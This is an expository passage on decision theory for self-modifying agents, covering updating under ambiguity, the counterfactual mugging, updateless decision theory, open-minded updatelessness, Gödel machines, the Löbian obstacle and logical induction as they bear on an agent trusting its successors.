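An agent with a set of priors can prefer red to black and also prefer black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, if it values each bet by its worst case. Its priors all give red a probability of 1/3, and they give black anything from 0 to 2/3. If a winning bet pays 1, red is worth 1/3 under every prior, and black is worth 0 in the worst case. Black-or-yellow is worth 2/3 under every prior, and red-or-yellow is worth 1/3 in the worst case.

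Now suppose the agent will first learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is, the agent gets 1; otherwise the agent can bet on red or black. Planning to bet on black amounts to betting on black-or-yellow, so the agent prefers that plan. When it learns that the ball is not yellow, it conditions each of its priors, and the probability of red then ranges from 1/3 to 1, and that of black from 0 to 2/3. The agent therefore bets on red, against its plan. By its original standard, switching to red lowers the value from 2/3 to 1/3.

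Ortoleva's rule does not prevent this. In the working-paper version of *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva 2010), an agent with a set of priors conditions all of them if each gave the evidence a probability above the threshold. Every prior here gives "not yellow" a probability of at least 1/3, so an agent with a threshold below 1/3 would condition them all and bet on red.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider (2003) avoid the inconsistency by restricting which sets of priors an agent may start with. If one prior in the set gives a certain probability to yellow, and another gives a certain probability to red given "not yellow", the set must also contain a prior that combines the two. For the urn, this adds priors under which the probability of red is as low as 1/9 or as high as 1, even though the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. A bet on black-or-yellow is then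 worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent plans to bet on red and does so. The agent is consistent, but it no longer has the preference that the set of priors was meant to explain.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff (2007) let the agent start with any set of priors and make the updating depend on its plan. After the evidence arrives, the agent conditions only some of its priors, selected so that its original plan remains the best. In the urn example, it could keep only the priors under which black is at least as likely as red. Black is then worth at least 1/2 and red at least 1/3, so the agent bets on black as planned. But its beliefs about the ball now depend on what it had intended to do.

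Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of infra-Bayesianism (2020) is meant for agents in a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. Their rule keeps all the priors but records two things for each. One is the probability it gave to every possibility that the evidence leaves open, without rescaling these to add up to 1. The other is the utility it led the agent to expect from the possibilities that the evidence rules out. If a prior gives black the probability *p*, it gives yellow 2/3 − *p*, and yellow would have paid 1. After "not yellow", the two bets are worth

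red: 1/3 + (2/3 − p) = 1 − p

black: p + (2/3 − p) = 2/3

Since *p* can be as high as 2/3, red is worth 1/3 in the worst case, and the agent bets on black. It gave the two plans these same values at the start. The agent comes close to acting on its first set of priors forever.

| Rule | Plan to bet on black | Plan to bet on red | Black after "not yellow" | Red after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
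| Condition every prior | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Epstein and Schneider | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Hanany and Klibanoff | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Kosoy and Appel | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

An agent that conditions every prior would have a reason to rewrite itself before it learned whether the ball was yellow. By its original set of priors, a successor that used Epstein and Schneider's rule would bet on red and get 1/3, which is no improvement. A successor that used either of the other two rules would bet on black and get 2/3, so the agent should be willing to pay up to 1/3 for that successor.

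Kosoy and Appel's rule also ties the agent's beliefs to its goals, because the amounts it records are measured in units of the agent's current utility. If a later rewrite changed the utility function but not these records, the successor would still choose partly by the old goals.

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2009) take such results as evidence that Ellsberg's preferences are a mistake. An agent that conditions every prior may pay to avoid free information, since it would do better betting in advance, without learning whether the ball was yellow. An agent that sticks to its plan lets its choice depend on something that can no longer happen. If yellow had paid nothing, an agent that follows Hanany and Klibanoff and one that follows Kosoy and Appel would both have bet on red, although they would have had the same evidence about the ball. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to letting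 sunk costs affect a decision. They suggest that preferring known odds is a habit that serves people well when somebody might be manipulating the odds, and that people misapply it in experiments.

Marciano Siniscalchi replied in the same year that refusing information can be sensible for an agent that expects to depart from its plan. The information is useful, but refusing it commits the agent to the plan, and sometimes the commitment is worth more. This answers the complaint about information, and an agent that can rewrite itself can accept the information and commit itself by a rewrite instead. The complaint about sunk costs still applies to the rewritten agent. It is as strong as Hammond's objection to Machina, and anyone who accepts that a risk already run can matter to a later choice has no reason to accept the complaint.

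## Choosing a policy by the original prior

An agent that updates a single prior by conditioning and maximises expected utility with a fixed discount factor normally follows its own plans, which the hyperbolic agent, the Allais agent and the agent with a set of priors can fail to do. This holds only if what happens after one observation does not depend on what the agent would have done after another, and a good predictor can create that dependence.

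### The counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Nesov's online post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). An honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You first learn these rules after the toss, when the predictor also tells you that the coin landed tails.

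Paying now can only cost you $100, but before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. If the predictor is imperfect but equally accurate about people who would pay and people who would refuse, paying is still the better policy as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time.

The person who has to drink the toxin in the toxin puzzle has already collected the million, whereas the person who has to pay in the mugging has received nothing and never will.

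An agent that conditions on the toss will refuse to pay after tails, because it then gives heads a probability of zero. If it knows about the bet before the toss, it can foresee this refusal, and would gain $4,950 in expectation by rewriting itself so that its successor pays. As in the Allais tree, adding a line such as "pay on tails" to its program may not be enough, because a successor that still conditions would pay up to $100 after tails to delete that line.

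Theorem 16 of Everitt and colleagues does not apply here, because the $10,000 depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. The researcher Martín Soto compares the effect of conditioning to a change of goals. Before the toss, the agent wants to do well in two possible worlds, and afterwards it wants to do well in only one of them.

### What a causal decision theorist would become

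An agent may not want the rewrite even before the toss. Suppose the predictor copies the agent's program on Tuesday, uses the copy to make its prediction, and announces the result of the toss on Thursday. Causal decision theory counts only what the rewrite would cause. On Monday, a rewrite would change the copy and so cause a better prediction. By Wednesday it is too late to change the copy, so the rewrite would only cost the agent $100 half the time. Evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for, still favours the rewrite on Wednesday, because the agent's choice is evidence of how its copy will choose.

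| When the agent can rewrite itself | Value to a causal decision theorist | Value to an evidential decision theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, before the copy | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Wednesday, after the copy | −$50 | $4,950 |
| Thursday, after tails | −$100 | −$100 |

These values apply to an agent that is sure it is not the copy. An agent that thinks it might be the predictor's simulation could have a reason to pay under either theory.

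Yudkowsky has described what a causal decision theorist would turn itself into if it started running on July 11, 2018. Its successor would abandon causal decision theory only in problems where a predictor's information came from contact with the agent after that date. Because this rule is general, it also covers predictors that the original agent never thought about.

The successor would therefore pay a predictor that copied its program on July 12 but refuse an equally reliable one that offered the same bet and had copied it on July 10. The earlier predictor would foresee the refusal and give the successor nothing on heads. The original agent has no reason to fix this, because nothing it does on July 11 can change a copy that already exists. If the original agent had started running a week later, the cutoff date would also be a week later.

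Yudkowsky concludes that rewriting does not remove the conflict between the agent's earlier and later selves, but only lets one of them win. He would rather build an agent whose decision theory never produces the conflict. He thinks that if an agent has the same information and utility function at two times, giving different answers is as bad as getting one answer to 2 + 2 in Dallas and another in Minneapolis. This is a good objection to treating the two predictors differently, but not to refusing after tails, because by then the agent has new information.

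### Updateless choice

Wei Dai proposed such a decision theory, which became known as updateless decision theory, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He imagines a program that takes everything the agent remembers and observes as input and produces an output. The program has a prior over the worlds it might be part of and a utility function that scores what happens in them. It evaluates how all these worlds would go if it gave a certain output to a certain input, without first ruling out the worlds that conflict with the input.

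If E stands for an expectation under the prior, the two ways of choosing are:

conditioning: after observation o, take the action a with the highest E[U | o, a]

updateless choice: follow the policy π with the highest E[U | π]

Dai writes the mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. If its policy is to pay, it ends with $0 after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. If its policy is to refuse, it ends with $100 either way. The difference is $4,950, as before, and it does not shrink when the agent learns the coin landed tails.

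An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an agent states the probability that each ball drawn from an urn is red, and it scores better the more accurate it is. The urn starts with five red balls and five white ones. The best policy gives red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw and, if that ball is red, 4/9 on the second, just as conditioning would. The worlds where the first ball was white don't affect which answer is best after a red ball, because the agent would not give that answer in them. The ore robot's policy of surveying and then digging where the reading indicates is also the best one by its prior. Choosing a policy by the prior and conditioning on evidence can disagree only when the agent's response to one observation affects what happens in worlds where it observes something else.

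Dai's original version chose one output at a time. Demski and colleagues explain how this can go wrong, using an agent that must twice choose between a red and a green button and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it is more than 2/3 likely to press red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one. Dai fixed this in 2010 by having the agent choose its whole policy at once.

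*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) shows that an agent must both choose a whole policy, or decision rule, and stop conditioning on its observations in order to act as it would ideally have committed to act. If it compared the two policies using its updated beliefs after tails, it would value paying at −$100 and refusing at $0, so it would refuse.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that choosing policies is never worse than conditioning, because an agent that chooses policies can always act as if it were conditioning, but not the other way round. In one example, less artificial than the mugging, someone is about to steal an agent's source code. An agent that conditions will pay for a chance to commit to refusing blackmail. An updateless agent does not need to pay for this commitment if refusing is already its best policy.

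The updateless agent therefore seems to have no reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues proved that it never strictly prefers to do so if the agent's results depend only on how it behaves.

### How it differs from resolute choice

Resolute and updateless agents that hear about the mugging before the toss will both pay after tails. The resolute agent updates on the result and comes to prefer keeping its money, but pays because it planned to. The updateless agent never forms that preference. In this it resembles Machina's agent, which still counts the risks it has already run.

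A resolute agent and an updateless agent can act differently in Nesov's version, where the agent hears about the bet only after the coin has landed. The resolute agent has no earlier plan to carry out. The updateless agent works out which policy it would have chosen by its prior and follows that policy, although it never adopted it. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* (2026) describes resoluteness as an agent's relation to an earlier plan, and updatelessness as the point of view from which an agent selects its policy.

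McClennen's defence of resolute choice does not easily extend to paying after tails, because it relies on the later self also having a reason to follow the plan. An agent that conditions on tails can defend paying only from its earlier point of view. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) quotes McClennen's description of resolute choice as a cooperative arrangement between a present self and its future selves. It proposes that these selves agree on an undominated plan, meaning that no other plan does at least as well in every case and better in some case. This standard does not settle whether to pay in the mugging, because paying does better on heads and refusing does better on tails. The updateless agent's cooperating selves are the one that sees heads and the one that sees tails, and the one that sees tails pays and gets nothing in return.

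Whether paying makes sense therefore depends on what the agent values. Dai's utility function scores all the worlds in the prior, so $10,000 in the heads world still counts after the coin lands tails. Someone who cares only about the world she turns out to be in has no such reason to pay, though she would have had a reason to commit herself to paying before the flip.

### Bound by an early prior

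An updateless agent never re-evaluates its policy, so all its choices depend on the prior it had when it knew least. A commenter on Nesov's post illustrates this with a second predictor, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the first. Suppose an agent's prior assigns probability p to meeting the second predictor and 1 − p to meeting the first. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and one of refusing $10,000 × p. If p is above about 0.33, the agent will refuse to pay the first predictor, even after it has overwhelming evidence that the second does not exist.

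An agent could avoid some of these mistakes by conditioning on evidence for a while and then rewriting itself to be updateless, using its current beliefs as the prior. Waiting improves the prior but loses some of the benefits of commitment. For example, if the agent waits until it knows that a coin has landed tails, its new prior will give tails a probability of 1, and its successor will not pay.

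*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a related problem. Updateless choice makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, but a realistic agent must be able to think of new possibilities.

In 2024, Soto argued that no simple rule resolves this conflict between learning and commitment. The conflict arises even for mathematical facts. A predictor could replace the coin with the trillionth digit of pi, counting even as heads and odd as tails. An agent that does not know the digit would want to commit to paying. The commitment is useless if the agent's later choice depends on what it learns about the digit, but knowing the digit, or the mathematics behind it, might be useful elsewhere.

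Soto thinks this problem is common when agents deal with each other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does can be forced to swerve, so each has a reason to commit to driving straight before looking. Thinking about what the other driver will do is also a way of learning about it, so each has a reason to commit before thinking much, but if both commit to driving straight, they crash.

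Soto argues that an agent that learns everything and then decides which facts to use has already lost the advantage of commitment if that decision depends on the facts. If the decision does not depend on them, the agent is simply being updateless. He thinks possible agents vary in which kinds of information they update on, and that most superintelligent agents are unlikely to settle on the same kinds.

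Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still respond as its past self would have wanted. Knowing the digit of pi would therefore do it no harm. This is right for an agent whose prior already specifies a good response to everything it might learn. Soto replies in the online discussion *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* that every prior has a limit, and that the agent will reach it long before it knows enough to commit itself forever.

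### Letting the prior grow

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes a compromise for agents that think of new hypotheses. A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the new hypothesis and keeps its policy. An *open-minded* one works out the prior it should have had at the start if it had known about the hypothesis. It then follows the policy that is best by that prior, among those consistent with its past actions. It does not condition the new prior on its observations.

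Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. A normal predictor drives straight only if it foresees that Alice will swerve in response. A crazy predictor always drives straight. Alice gets −10 in a crash, −1 if she swerves while the predictor drives straight, and 0 if the predictor swerves and she does not. If she always drives straight, she gets 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a crazy one. If she swerves whenever the predictor drives straight, she gets −1 against both. Swerving is therefore the better policy if the probability of a crazy predictor is above 1/10.

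Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, so she adopts the policy of always driving straight. She then sees the predictor driving straight at her, and the new hypothesis occurs to her. What she does next depends on how she chooses and on the prior probability she now thinks it should have had:

| Alice's way of choosing | Crazy predictor has prior probability 0.05 | Crazy predictor has prior probability 0.5 |
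|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | Drives straight | Drives straight |
| Open-minded | Drives straight | Swerves |
| Conditions on what she sees | Swerves | Swerves |

The open-minded Alice can still crash, for example, if the probability was 0.05 and the predictor really was crazy. She accepts this because the same policy would make a normal predictor swerve.

Other agents can exploit open-mindedness. If a normal predictor knows that Alice will give the new hypothesis a probability of 0.5, it can drive straight to make her think of that hypothesis. She then swerves and gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both choose the best policy by its revised prior and be safe from such exploitation. They favor choosing the best policy. A reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up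 value. Macé and colleagues replied that the agent gives up no expected value by the prior it now thinks it should have had.

### Demski's defence

Abram Demski defended open-mindedness in 2024 and extended it to hypotheses that the agent had considered from the start. He imagines that the predictor in the mugging comes back every week and asks for another $100, always over the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have paid $10,000 every week to an agent that would have kept paying after tails. By the original prior, each week's bet is as good as the first, so an updateless agent pays forever. Demski expects many people to feel that at some point they would be wasting money on a world that does not exist.

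Demski's more persuasive argument is about where the prior comes from. In a thought experiment, we can stipulate that the coin is fair, but a real agent needs a broad prior to learn about the world at all, and a broad prior will include many strange worlds that reward strange policies. An updateless agent might keep following policies suited to those worlds whatever it observed. He also points out that people who build an AI may not know which of two priors represents their own beliefs. They would want the AI to find out which one does and change its prior accordingly, rather than compromise between the two forever.

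He suggests, without fully endorsing it, that an agent might choose its policy by a prior that includes its older evidence but not its most recent. Such an agent might pay the weekly predictor for ten weeks and then stop, once its prior included the result of the toss. Soto replies that there is no general way to tell in advance which updates are safe, so the agent will lose some of the benefits of commitment wherever it updates.

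Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) makes a more definite proposal. Suppose an AI gives a probability of one half to people valuing puppies and one half to their valuing rainbows, and will soon find out which is true. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. People might care only about the world they live in, or they might also care about what the AI would have made in the other possible world, where people have different values.

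| Policy | People care about their own world | People care about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |

If people care about both worlds, an updateless AI always makes rainbows, even after it learns that people value puppies. A commenter on *Geometric UDT* thought this was correct, since rainbows take fewer resources to make and it does not matter which world one is in. Demski replies that this would be right if people valued puppies and rainbows equally, but the probabilities here describe uncertainty about what people really value.

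His solution is to choose a policy as if the two hypotheses were bargaining. If there is no agreement, the AI does what an agent that conditions would do, which is worth 90 if people value puppies and 100 if they value rainbows. The AI looks for a policy that improves on both numbers and maximises the product of the two gains. Always making rainbows is worth 0 if people value puppies, so it is ruled out. In this example, any policy that raises one number lowers the other, so the AI falls back on making whatever people turn out to value.

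The method has trouble when two hypotheses are exact opposites, because any policy that helps one hurts the other. The product of the gains is then zero at best, even for a policy that would benefit every other hypothesis.

### Whether an open mind is stable

Open-mindedness can give an agent a new motive to rewrite itself. The bargained policy is worth 95 under the AI's 50/50 prior, and always making rainbows is worth 100. If the AI judged rewrites by that prior, it would give up as much as 5 to become an ordinary updateless agent that ignored what people turned out to value.

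Demski notes that the bargained policy is also the best under some other prior, which he calls "fair". Here the fair prior gives puppies a probability of 10/19, and all three policies are worth about 94.7. An AI that judged rewrites by the fair prior would therefore have no reason to make or refuse this one.

The agent that stops paying after ten weeks has a similar problem. Each further week of paying is worth $4,950 by its original prior, so at the start it would want to delete the rule that makes it stop. It would keep the rule only if it already trusted its later prior more than its current one.

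Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded only if at least one of three conditions holds. The first is that open-mindedness takes more computation. The second is that the agent expects open-mindedness to lead to beliefs or preferences it does not now endorse. The third is that others treat open-minded agents differently, for instance because a closed-minded policy is easier to predict and so makes a more convincing commitment.

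Alice's game meets the last condition, because a normal predictor will swerve for a closed-minded driver but not for one whose mind it can change. If she could close her mind before the game, she would get 0 instead of −1 against a normal predictor and −10 instead of −1 against a crazy one. She should do it if the probability of a crazy predictor is below 1/10. But she has not thought of crazy predictors by then, so closing her mind seems to her to carry no risk.

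## Whether an agent can trust a successor it cannot predict

In Theorem 16 of Everitt and colleagues, an agent knows exactly how every rewrite would change its behaviour. An agent that wants a more capable successor cannot know this. If a chess program could work out every move a stronger program would make, it could play those moves itself and would gain nothing from the rewrite. But the weaker program might still have good reason to expect the stronger one to win more games.

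Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) made this observation a requirement for theories of self-modification and called it the Vingean principle. As Demski and colleagues describe it, a theory must cover agents that cannot predict what a successor will do and have to judge it by more general facts about how it reasons. The aim is to find designs that *tile*. A feature of an agent tiles if the agent approves only successors that share it, so that the feature repeats in each successor like the pattern on a tiled floor.

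### Rewriting only after a proof

The Gödel machine relies on proof instead of prediction. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) gives it an initial program with two parts. One part acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for a rewrite of the program and a proof that making the rewrite now has a higher expected utility than leaving the program alone. The proofs use axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the environment and the utility function, which also accounts for the computing resources used. Once the search finds such a rewrite and proof, the machine makes the rewrite, even if this replaces the proof searcher.

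The proof only has to show which option is better, so the machine need not calculate how much either is worth. Suppose the machine starts with a general learning method that needs a very long set-up phase, but it could earn the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. A short proof may be enough to show that it should abandon the set-up and start pressing.

Schmidhuber proves that such a machine does not take the first improvement it finds and miss a better one, because it compares rewriting now with leaving the program alone, which means continuing the search. Suppose a rewrite available now is worth 70, and continuing to search would lead to one worth 90, even allowing for the delay. The claim that rewriting now is better is then false, so the machine cannot prove it if its axioms are true. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which is not quite enough.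 Consistent axioms can still misdescribe the hardware, and the machine could then prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine judges every rewrite by its present utility function, so it is a realistic agent that accepts only improvements it can prove. Schmidhuber also describes a version that accepts a rewrite once it has proved that the change will not make things worse. This version might replace its utility function with a different one if it could prove that the results would be equally good by the old one.

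The Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent set of axioms for arithmetic always leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time will also fail to find many proofs that exist. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people could not do much either. But people often adopt a method because it has worked well in tests. His machine can use test results too, since its axioms can include probabilities, but it must still prove that the results justify the rewrite.

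The problem is more serious when a rewrite's value depends on proofs that the successor will find later. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine might easily prove that doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher is worthwhile. But a faster searcher is useful only if the rewrites it leads to are good, and the machine has not yet found the proofs for them. Unless it can show the benefit in some other way, it has to assume that whatever its axioms prove is true.

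### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that an agent that reasons by proof cannot safely make this assumption about its own axioms. Suppose a parent and its successor both use a set of axioms T, and each may act only after proving from T that the action is safe. The parent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved from T that the action is safe.
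2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, everything the successor does will be safe.

The parent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. The second step is the problem, because of Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement S, let □S mean "T proves S". The theorem is that if T proves □S → S ("if T proves S, then S is true"), then T proves S.

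The proof uses a self-referential statement L, constructed with Gödel's methods to be equivalent to □L → S, or "if T proves this statement, then S is true". It also relies on T being able to check proofs, so that whenever T proves something, T can also prove that it has done so.

1. Suppose T proves □S → S.
2. T can work out what would follow if it had a proof of L. It would then have a proof of □L → S, because that is what L means. It would also have a proof of □L, because it can check its proof of L. Putting these together would give it a proof of S. T therefore proves □L → □S.
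3. From steps 1 and 2, T proves □L → S.
4. This is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
5. T can check that proof, so it also proves □L.
6. From steps 3 and 5, T proves S.

These steps work for any S. If T contained the parent's second step for every possible action, T would prove that every action was safe, including driving off a cliff. If T contained the assumption that every statement it proves is true, it would also prove that 0 = 1. The parent can rely on T for an action that the parent has already proved safe, but then it has to do the successor's work in advance.

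### A chain of weaker successors

A parent can still trust a successor whose axioms are weaker than its own. Let T₀ be a standard set of axioms for arithmetic. T₁ adds the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁. A parent that uses T₂ can therefore trust a successor that uses T₁. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because none of these systems includes the assumption that its own theorems are true.

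| Agent | Its axioms | Whose unseen proofs it can trust | Can it approve the next agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | T₂ | T₁ and T₀ | Yes |
| Parent | T₁ | T₀ | Yes |
| Child | T₀ | Only systems weaker than T₀ | Not if the next agent also uses T₀ |

The grandparent can also rely on the parent's approval of the child, since it trusts everything that T₁ proves. But the child cannot approve even an exact copy of itself. Starting with T₁₀₀ would allow 100 such handovers instead of two, but no more. An agent could instead use a system that lets it trust all the numbered systems at once, but it would have to give its successor one of the numbered systems, which would again allow only a finite number of handovers.

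Each successor can also prove less than its parent. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new ones according to fixed rules. For a hydra of any particular height, T₀ can prove that the player will win whatever order she cuts the heads in, but it cannot prove this for all heights at once. T₁ can, because it includes the assumption that all those separate proofs are correct. The parent could therefore approve a general policy of fighting hydras, while the child would have to consider each height separately.

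Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper offers some technical ways around the obstacle. In one, called parametric polymorphism, every generation uses the same axioms, which mention an unspecified whole number k. If k is greater than 0, an agent may assume that whatever these axioms prove about k is true of k − 1. Löb's argument then fails because the statement the agent may believe differs slightly from the one the axioms prove.

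For example, suppose each agent may act only after proving that a reactor will stay safe for the next k steps. At step 1, the parent considers building a successor that will act at step 2. The successor will have to prove that the reactor stays safe until step 2 + k. The parent can conclude only that it stays safe until step 2 + (k − 1). But that is step 1 + k, which is as far ahead as the parent has to prove safety. After handling the case where k is 0 separately, the parent can approve the successor, which can later approve its own successor in the same way.

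The disadvantage is that no agent in the line ever proves that the reactor will be safe forever. Someone studying the axioms from outside can show that they remain consistent for every k, and so be confident about any number of steps, but the agents cannot show this themselves. It is also unclear what it would mean for a real agent to hold beliefs about k.

### Learning to trust later beliefs

The obstacle arises for agents that demand proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but Demski and colleagues note that he did not prove that a probabilistic agent would tile.

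An agent may have its successor's complete code and still not know what the code will do, because it has not had time to run it. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this uncertainty, since it requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows. For example, an agent sure of the rules of arithmetic would have to be sure of the 87,653rd digit of π.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as it computes for longer. Each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.3 means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 30 cents. Traders can use any strategy that a computer can work out reasonably quickly. The algorithm is a *logical inductor* if no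 such trader can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose a share that pays $1 if the nth digit of π is a 7 sold for 50 cents for every n. A trader could sell one share for each n and would pay out on about one in ten, for an average profit of 40 cents a share. A logical inductor's prices must therefore move towards 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. This lets the inductor have sensible beliefs about a calculation long before it could finish it.

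A logical inductor can also learn to trust axioms that it cannot prove consistent. One that uses the axioms of arithmetic becomes almost certain that no proof up to a given length derives a contradiction from them, even if that length grows extremely fast from day to day. It never becomes certain that this holds for proofs of every length. It learns the same limited trust in any other consistent axioms, including stronger ones such as those of standard set theory, whereas the agents that reasoned by proof could trust only weaker systems.

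Trusting a successor also requires beliefs about beliefs, which can create paradoxes. Suppose a share pays $1 if the statement "today's price of this share is below 50 cents" is true, and nothing if it is false. At 40 cents, the statement is true and the share is worth $1. At 60 cents, the statement is false and the share is worth nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price settles so close to 50 cents that traders cannot reliably tell whether it is above or below.

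A logical inductor expects its later probabilities to equal its present ones on average. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why this is not enough for it to trust its later self. Suppose an agent gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and expects to become certain of the wrong answer later. If the claim is true, its later probability will be 0, and if the claim is false, it will be 1. The average is still 0.5, but the agent would be foolish to let its later self decide anything.

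Logical inductors also have a stronger property that rules this out, which resembles Dorst's principle of Trust. For any threshold t, once the inductor has been running long enough,

P(claim | later probability of the claim > t) is at least about t

For example, a logical inductor should now give a claim a probability of at least about 0.95, conditional on later giving it a probability above 0.95.

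The threshold has to be slightly blurred, so that a later probability barely above t hardly counts. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* describes this as limited-precision access to future beliefs. The blurring is necessary because of paradoxical statements such as "my later probability for this statement will be below 0.95". If the later probability is 0.95 or slightly more, the statement is false, so an agent with a sharp threshold would have to be confident in a statement it knew to be false.

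### Why this does not yet give trust in a successor

All these results describe what happens in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues have only weak bounds on how long that takes. They prove that setting all of a logical inductor's probabilities to zero on day 23 would not stop it from meeting their criterion. An agent that had to decide on day 23 whether to rewrite itself would therefore have no guarantee that its trust in its successor was justified. The algorithm is also very inefficient, and it does not make decisions, even about what to think about next.

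A limited tiling result covers an agent that uses a logical inductor to make decisions. At each step, the agent takes whichever of two actions has the higher expected utility. Under certain assumptions, it eventually expects its own choices over the next few steps to do at least as well as any rival procedure's, so it has no reason to hand over control.

The result covers only rival procedures whose actions the agent could quickly predict. The agent therefore learns not to replace itself with something simpler, but the result does not help it decide whether to trust a successor at least as capable as itself.

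The number of steps also has to stay fixed. The proof shows that the agent trusts itself for one step, then uses this to show that it trusts itself for two, and so on. Each extra step adds a condition that becomes approximately true only after enough time. If the agent kept looking further ahead, the conditions might never all hold on the same day. Even small doubts add up over a long plan. An agent that is 99% sure of carrying out each of 100 steps, given that it has carried out the earlier ones, has only about a 37% chance of completing them all, so it might reject the plan even though each step would have been worth taking.

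The result also assumes that the agent would still judge its options well after following some other procedure for a while. A learner has little evidence about situations it never enters, which is a particular problem for rewrites because an agent that has always refused a rewrite has never observed what it leads to. Finally, the utility function in this result depends only on the actions the agent takes, which excludes cases like the counterfactual mugging, where a predictor responds to what the agent would have done.

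### Trusting one's own decision rule

Demski and colleagues ask what an agent must believe about its own decisions to have no reason to change them, leaving aside how a limited agent forms its beliefs. If results depend only on behaviour, it is easy to prove that an updateless agent, which chooses its whole policy at once, never strictly prefers a rewrite. Instead of altering its circuits with a soldering iron, a robot could pretend to do so and then act as if it had.

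They do not find this theorem satisfying, because an agent that has already chosen all its actions has no unpredictable successor to trust. They return to Dai's original updateless agent, which chooses one action at a time and may not know what it will choose on other occasions. They first show that this agent does not strictly prefer to rewrite itself if every action in a good policy also looks good by itself. But this condition comes close to assuming that the agent makes good decisions, when the aim was to explain why the agent should believe that it does.

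Their main theorem needs five assumptions. The button game, which pays $10 for two green presses and $5 for two red ones, can illustrate them. Suppose that before the first press, someone offers the agent a rewrite that will make it press green the second time.

| Assumption | What it means | What it implies in the button game |
|---|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A rewrite fixes the agent's action in one other situation and cannot force further rewrites | The rewrite changes only the second press |
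| Fairness | A rewrite that forces an action is worth the same as taking that action without being forced | Pressing green and accepting the rewrite is worth $10, the same as pressing green twice |
| Faith in the joint best choice | The agent expects at least the full value of the best pair of actions, even if it knows the later action only as "the one that belongs to the best pair" | Pressing green, then pressing whichever button belongs to the best pair, is worth at least $10 |
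| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair | The button that looks best at the second press is the right one |
| Knowledge of the decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule, though it may not know what the rule will recommend | It will press the button that looks best |

Together, these assumptions imply that pressing green without the rewrite is worth at least $10. The rewrite is worth no more than $10, so the agent has no reason to prefer it. The same reasoning applies to any permitted rewrite. The agent can trust its later choice without knowing what that choice will be, because it knows how it will make it.

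Without coordination, the agent would want the rewrite. Suppose it is sure that it will press red the second time. Without a rewrite, its best option is to press red the first time too and get $5. With the rewrite, it can press green twice and get $10, so it should be willing to pay up to $5 for the rewrite.

Fairness depends on the world as well as the agent. It fails if someone rewards or punishes agents for how they think or what language their programs are written in, rather than only for what they do. It fails in the promise game of Miller and colleagues, where Alice responds to the agent's code. Demski and colleagues consider some fairness assumption unavoidable, since a world could punish every agent that left itself unchanged.

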